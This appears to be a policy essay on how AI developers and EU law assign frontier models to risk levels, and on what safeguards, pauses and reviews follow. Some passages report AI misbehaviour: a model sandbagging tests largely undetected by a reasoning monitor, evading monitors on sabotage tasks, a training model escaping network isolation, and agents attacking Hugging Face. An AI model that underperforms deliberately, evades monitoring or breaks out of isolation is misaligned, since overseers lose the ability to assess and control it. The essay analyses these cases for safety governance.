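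Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer offers some evidence that this caution was unnecessary. The upper end of its 95% interval for uplift at a typical task was 2.62, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But the limit applied to a whole plan, and small advantages can multiply over several steps. If an attack had five independent steps and a model made success at each one 1.42 times as likely, the trial's central estimate, success at all five would be 5.8 times as likely. The trial was too small to show whether advantages multiply like this in practice.

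OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already described in June how it was preparing for models that approached this level.

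### Two models Anthropic placed below a threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

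If Anthropic had decided that the model crossed the threshold, its policy would have required an "affirmative case", an account of the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and of how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold.

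Doubt led Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as above the threshold, but it placed Opus 4.6 below despite acknowledging serious doubt. The practical difference was smaller than the labels suggest, because Anthropic still did some of the work that a crossing would have required. But an outsider could reasonably ask how much harder it would have had to be to rule out a crossing before Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 above the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, and the question lost much of its practical importance.

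Claude Mythos 5 raised a different problem in June 2026. Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to do harm with chemical or biological weapons, but that it was below the company's threshold for novel weapons. These findings are compatible because a model can greatly help an expert team without being able to replace the world-class specialist described in that threshold.

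Two weeks before it published those findings, Anthropic revised the threshold to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. In 2025, its higher threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The finding about Mythos 5 sounds much closer to that description than to the new one, so readers can learn little from "below the threshold" unless they know which version Anthropic used. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, and the new wording may well describe the danger better.

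### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification of Astra. It based its first announcement, on 7 August 2026, on early test results and experts' assessments, and had reached its conclusion only the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattack, in a post on the path to the model's release. It released Astra two days later.

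Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some old flaws from its training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

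OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised it for safety but did not suggest where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

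Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

One browser and one operating system may not count as the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Irregular's results suggest that some well-protected systems were still beyond Astra's abilities. But a failure in one test doesn't cancel a success in another, because each test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The classification seems reasonable, though the published evidence would also have supported "cannot rule out".

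As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. It used four tests of the troubleshooting and practical knowledge that a novice might need. Because safety training makes Astra refuse some questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a success.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
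| Troubleshooting of published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, but one only after the adjustment for refusals. The precaution therefore affects the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a level. Setting the cut-offs also takes judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the virology test in the first row, but Anthropic's cut-off for Opus 4 was the average expert's score, 22.1%, while OpenAI's is close to the 80th-percentile expert's score. A model that scored 25% would reach Anthropic's cut-off but not OpenAI's.

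OpenAI decided that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, because it missed the cut-offs on all four tests for that level. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI said their cut-offs were difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Astra was below High for AI self-improvement. On one of OpenAI's tests, it solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI considered that a meaningful improvement over Sol but below the score it would expect from a High model.

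OpenAI did not assign Astra a level for loss of control, but its system card describes abilities that resemble parts of its loss-of-control tiers. Tier 2 includes a model that can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. But when it tried to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor always noticed. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. These results would make it hard to rule out Tier 2 on the basis of stealth, although the tier also requires expert-level work.

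Any "below" finding about Astra could be wrong if the model hid its abilities during testing. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

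Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and it didn't try to hide its reasoning when OpenAI only told it that the reasoning was monitored. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol in most of its tests. But the earlier calculation used a test that misses only 10% of dangerous models, and nobody can assume that rate if those models fail the test on purpose. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High for self-improvement therefore depends partly on its belief that Astra was trying to do well.

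### Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon

By autumn 2026, precautionary language had become routine. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, it applied the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as it had for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. The phrase describes how the company handled the model and leaves open whether the model had crossed the threshold.

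Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed in October. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first gave the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders and said that releasing such capabilities safely required a phased approach. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against "tracked" levels as well as the company's critical capability levels, and considers whether Argon might have recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them.

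thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. Google's report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, defines a critical level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. A model for which Google can't rule out such a level may have those abilities, but other obstacles could still prevent the harm. thezvi did not think Argon was dangerous enough to raise major alarms.

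He also complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the 217-page report meant. This is a serious problem for precautionary classification, because a model that barely missed being ruled out can get the same label as one that almost certainly crossed the threshold, so outsiders need to know how close each model came.

### Does precaution blur the levels?

Some readers objected to this ambiguity as early as Opus 4. In comments on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had, and wondered whether the distinction let the company avoid technically breaking an earlier promise.

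The confusion can occur within a single document. Astra's system card opens its assessment of dangerous capabilities by stating that the model "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later, it explains that the biological classification is precautionary and that laboratory studies might change it. Someone who read only the first statement would think that OpenAI was equally sure of both classifications.

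Assigning a level as a precaution can also hide a later increase in danger. Suppose a company treats a model as High because it can't rule that level out, and a year later the model's successor does give novices enough help to make a weapon. The successor gets the same label, even though it is much more dangerous.

One reply is that the purpose of a level is to determine which safeguards a company uses. An engineer protecting a model's weights needs to know how strong the protection must be, and can do that job without knowing how confident the company is in the level. A company that waits for proof before strengthening its safeguards might get that proof only when an attack happens.

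This is a good reason to act on doubt, but developers should still disclose the doubt. A developer could publish its finding separately from its decision, for example by saying "we think this model is probably below the threshold, but we are protecting it as if it were above." It could also state what evidence would change its mind and when it will review the classification. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that further study might lead them to revise a precautionary classification. That helps, but a precaution without a review date can easily become permanent.

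### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A more serious objection is that developers have a reason not to put a model in a high level if doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, this was one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its own policy in February 2026. The company argued that its incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

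A developer can act on this incentive without lying. In the earlier calculation, the model with a 2.6% chance of having crossed should be restricted if a wrong clearance is 100 times as bad as a wrong restriction. But much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, while the company would lose the sales from a restricted model. If the company counted only its own losses, the ratio might be 10, and it would release the model. It would also release the model if it kept the ratio at 100 but started with a 5% chance instead of 20%. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that either assumption was unreasonable.

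Precaution stops a developer from using the lack of proof as a reason to choose a lower level. But it also makes burdensome classifications more common, which gives the developer a stronger motive to find reasons for ruling a threshold out. The Opus 4.6 case is consistent with that worry, since crossing the threshold would have created new duties, but it is also consistent with an honest judgement that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

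Anthropic responded mainly by making the consequences less severe. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold for automated research commits Anthropic to pursuing the goals in its public safety roadmap, but it does not treat those goals as hard commitments. In November 2026, about nine months after the change, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. We would expect this if milder consequences made companies more candid, but AI research had also sped up in the meantime, so we can't tell from one case which factor mattered more. A declaration with few consequences also does less to protect people.

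Williams and Freund still think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave promises in its policy that it would break under pressure. They point out that Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause based on what competitors were doing. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in place and relied on that clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

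Astra is some evidence that companies will accept a classification that hurts their business. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, then publicly placed it in the highest level on its scale. The commercial harm was limited, however, because OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement. A company that expected a Critical classification to block a release for a year would face a much harder choice. Declaring a dangerous capability can also be good publicity, since it shows customers that the model is powerful.

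Outside judgement addresses the problem more directly, because an independent evaluator doesn't lose sales when a model is placed in a higher level. Such an evaluator can add judgements like METR's view that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI research. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model meets a very demanding definition of highly capable and the company considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will, for now, effectively be "grading its own homework".

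## What developers do with the level

After a company assigns a model to a high level, it has to decide which safeguards to apply and whether to delay training or release. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to fairly specific measures at their lower levels, but their commitments are much less specific at the levels closest to existential harm, where the measures would be most burdensome.

### Where each duty begins

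OpenAI requires stronger security for every High model during development. High models in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity also need safeguards against misuse before release, and those in cybersecurity need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A Critical model in any domain needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards, and promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

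A model that is High only for AI research gets the lightest treatment, which is stronger security alone. This gap is strange because such a model could, by definition, assist every researcher at OpenAI, which would put it in a good position to tamper with its successors. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively favors requiring safeguards against misalignment at this level too.

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, its staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The critic objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how sure the group must be. He also considers good behaviour in tests weak evidence that a model is not scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur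 during testing.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the two models, but a test of this size can miss rare catastrophic behaviour. If a model did something catastrophic on one task in 100,000, a test of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of missing it, even if the model never noticed that it was being tested.

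Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
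| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems' abilities, inclinations, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
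| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and submit its reports to outside review | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious employees and the AI itself |

Anthropic already uses the ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and controls against theft. At the misalignment threshold, however, its only firm duty is to describe the situation. Anthropic also expects to meet the stricter recommendation for the industry, but doesn't guarantee it.

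### What OpenAI stopped for Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might be Critical for cyberattack. The company was responding to both events at once, so measures that the attack had already prompted could easily be mistaken for responses to the Critical level.

| Measure | When | What prompted it |
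|---|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July attack | Hugging Face |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | For two weeks, following the attack | Hugging Face |
| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools | From 7 August | Possible Critical level |
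| Required the strictest security for Astra's research jobs, and kept many on hold until they met it | August | Possible Critical level |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first | From release on 3 September | Critical level |

The hold on the largest run is the hardest to attribute. In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI linked its wider slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI changed its conduct because it had found that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The final classification didn't stop the largest run, which OpenAI restarted four days before announcing that classification.

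After that finding, OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra that already met the new security requirements. Read strictly, the 2025 promise required OpenAI to stop everything until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI could reply that it was defining stronger requirements as it went, and that Astra was only possibly Critical at the time. But it had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it still described that update as future work.

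As a safeguard, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests using known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts against Astra would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs filters, closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and limits on access.

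OpenAI stopped training again in September, this time because of an incident rather than a level. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

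Both broad training pauses in 2026 followed breaches, while the Critical level led to tighter security, delays to particular jobs and a narrower release. This matters for existential harm because a company that pauses training only after a breach is relying on being able to recover from the first one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment.

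Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

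Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

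Anthropic also found that its thresholds did less than it had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models came close to some thresholds, but it was unclear whether they had crossed them, and Anthropic could not make a strong case for industry-wide action from that uncertainty. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites RAND, which judges that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

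Anthropic replaced the promise with three things:

- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, which cover all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. They describe the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap**, a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.
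- **Recommendations for the whole industry**, which Anthropic promotes but won't follow unconditionally on its own.

Anthropic also kept a conditional promise to delay development. If it has built or is about to build a model that crosses its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But it will end the delay once it believes it no longer has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

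The collective action argument is right that a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others, but it assumes that their speed is fixed. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so its progress is part of what the others are trying to keep up with. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR was still measuring the speedup at Anthropic when the company's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably think that.

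Williams and Freund worry that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act, and they doubt that a report in which Anthropic admits unacceptable risk but defends a release would have the same effect. They also fear that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem requires collective action. Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level.

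Their view became more favourable as they studied the policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they considered the loss smaller than some other critics did. Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and it had promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. They particularly valued that the reports cover unreleased models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

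*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the company's failings. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including very aggressive filtering in biology and a delay to Mythos. These are good evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show what it would do if a safeguard meant falling behind for a year.

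OpenAI's pauses are a partial test of the argument. The company stopped training its most capable models twice in one summer and autumn, without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and it remained a leading developer. So a company can stop for a couple of weeks and remain a leading developer. This is little evidence about the effects of a pause of many months, which the highest levels might require.

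### When everyone's share is small

Both companies also allow for *marginal-risk reasoning*, in which a developer argues that its model adds little to the danger because comparable models already exist. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

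OpenAI may release a Critical model whatever its rivals do, as long as it judges the safeguards sufficient. It justified Astra's release on that basis. Fortune (2025), however, reported the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning can fail. Suppose there would be 0.02 catastrophic attacks a year without advanced AI. Five companies then release equally dangerous models, any one of which is enough to raise the rate to 0.10. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another, and the rate stays at 0.10. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have added 0.08 attacks a year, or one every twelve and a half years.

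The order of release also matters, because the first company to release adds the whole 0.08 and the other four add nothing. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to release first and then follow.

OpenAI's conditions don't fully prevent this. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50%. Once attackers can use the competitor's model, OpenAI could cut its own rate to 60% with little effect on the overall risk, and still claim stronger safeguards than the competitor. If every other company followed the same rule, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. The clause also doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the competitor improves.

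The critic of OpenAI's framework approves of the clause, though he doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. He would rather a company announce that it is lowering its standards than lower them quietly, and he thinks the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. An attacker needs only one model, but each additional model that might escape human control adds a separate chance of disaster. If each of five companies has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model in a year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Removing any one company reduces it to 3.9%, so no company's contribution is zero.

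Anthropic addresses part of the problem through disclosure. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the risk from the industry is high and relies on marginal reasoning to go ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is better than reporting only the marginal figure, but five companies could all publish such reports honestly and still add a total of 0.08 attacks a year.

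A better test would estimate the total risk if every comparable company did the same thing, but someone would have to set the acceptable total and make all the companies respect it. OpenAI has moved towards this view. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, its proposals of November 2026 include shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. They would first have to prove that people can monitor the model well enough. OpenAI might find that hard, since it reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

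### New rules and outside reviews

OpenAI has published its new safety rules piecemeal since August. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration and is still writing a framework for it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October, but the Model Spec covers how models should behave and doesn't address what happens when they become dangerous.

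By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. None of these publications is a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

Many of the new rules depend on a model's stage of development and what it can access, not on whether it is High or Critical. In August, for example, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. This allows protection to begin before anyone has settled the model's level. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a model is "as capable as Sol", and it is unclear how much the public levels will matter once the new rules are complete.

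Anthropic's outside reviews have begun. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of one part of the August report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

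METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November and drew on much more non-public information. Anthropic could redact this information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The second review assessed models dated 15 July, and both reviews came out more than three months after that date.

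Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has made agreements with four evaluators, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

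Most of this review is still voluntary. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Its November 2026 declaration was based on future models, so on a strict reading a report covering only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models would not trigger the requirement. However, Anthropic also lists outside review among the measures it will take once it reaches the threshold.

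## How regulators sort models

Laws in the European Union and the United States sort AI models more coarsely than developers do. Each law mostly relies on one threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, including grading those models more finely themselves.

### The European presumption

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has a special class for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the special class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP),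 which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model belongs in the class if it is one of the most advanced at the time or has an equivalent impact, and that the models in the class may change as the technology improves and society adapts. For weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI instead compared models with a fixed year. With a moving comparison, a model could in principle drop out of the class because newer models had overtaken it, even if it was still just as dangerous.

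The compute threshold changes only if the Commission amends it. The Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. Doubt therefore counts against the developer, much as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

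*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. Evidence that a model does badly on difficult tasks would therefore help a developer more than a promise of good safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters (the model's learned weights), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion is a poor guide to catastrophic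 risk, because a popular office assistant could meet it while an obscure model that could help design a pathogen did not.

Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model that has them belongs to the class even if its training took less compute, and its developer would have to notify the Commission. But Article 51 sets no benchmark score for those capabilities, so the FLOP count is the only definite threshold a developer can check.

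### Grading above the line

The Act does not rank models within the special class. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP carries the same legal duties as one trained with a hundred times as much. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
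- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties until an official European standard replaces it. Those who don't follow the code have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code is the part of the European rules most similar to the developers' own scales.

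The code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer to define *systemic risk tiers*. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities, but they can also take into account how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must leave a safety margin. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

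Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. Few official requirements concern models that nobody has built yet, so this one is especially relevant to anyone who expects dangerous capabilities soon.

The developer still chooses what each tier means, so two companies could put identical models in different tiers and both follow the code. OpenAI wrote its compliance tiers partly to meet the code. Its classification of Astra as Critical did not move the model into a stricter legal class, because the Act has none.

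### Two models on either side of the line

A common estimate of training computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. Training uses 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. A second developer trains an identical model on 9 trillion tokens and uses 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

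Both developers have the basic duties described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the second developer's FLOP count triggers the remaining duties.

| | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
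|---|---|---|
| Basic documentation and copyright duties | yes, with some exemptions for open-source models | yes, without those exemptions |
| Notify the Commission | no | yes, within two weeks |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | no | yes |
| Report serious incidents | no | yes |
| Protect the weights against theft | no | yes |
| Define risk tiers | no | yes, if the developer follows the code |
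| Largest fine for a breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | the same |

The left-hand column assumes that the first model has no high-impact capabilities and that the Commission has not designated it.

The second model was trained on an eighth more text, which would probably make very little difference to what it can do. The first model could also cross the threshold later, with further training that used about 4% as much computation as the original run, because the Act counts cumulative computation, including fine-tuning before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if another company did the fine-tuning, it would not automatically take on all of a developer's duties.

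A developer near the threshold could avoid the extra duties by stopping its training slightly early. This typically wouldn't help the companies with the most capable models, because their training runs are far over the threshold. The loophole matters more for developers some way behind them, whose models may still be capable enough to do harm.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

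The extra duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers, which include evaluating models before release, restricting access to the market and imposing fines. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the 3% limit would allow a fine of up to €600 million.

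The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the full access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

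The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. To judge their independence, it considers their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. METR had weaker protection for its independence when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission therefore could not use this measure against a developer that had followed every rule, even if its model were very dangerous.

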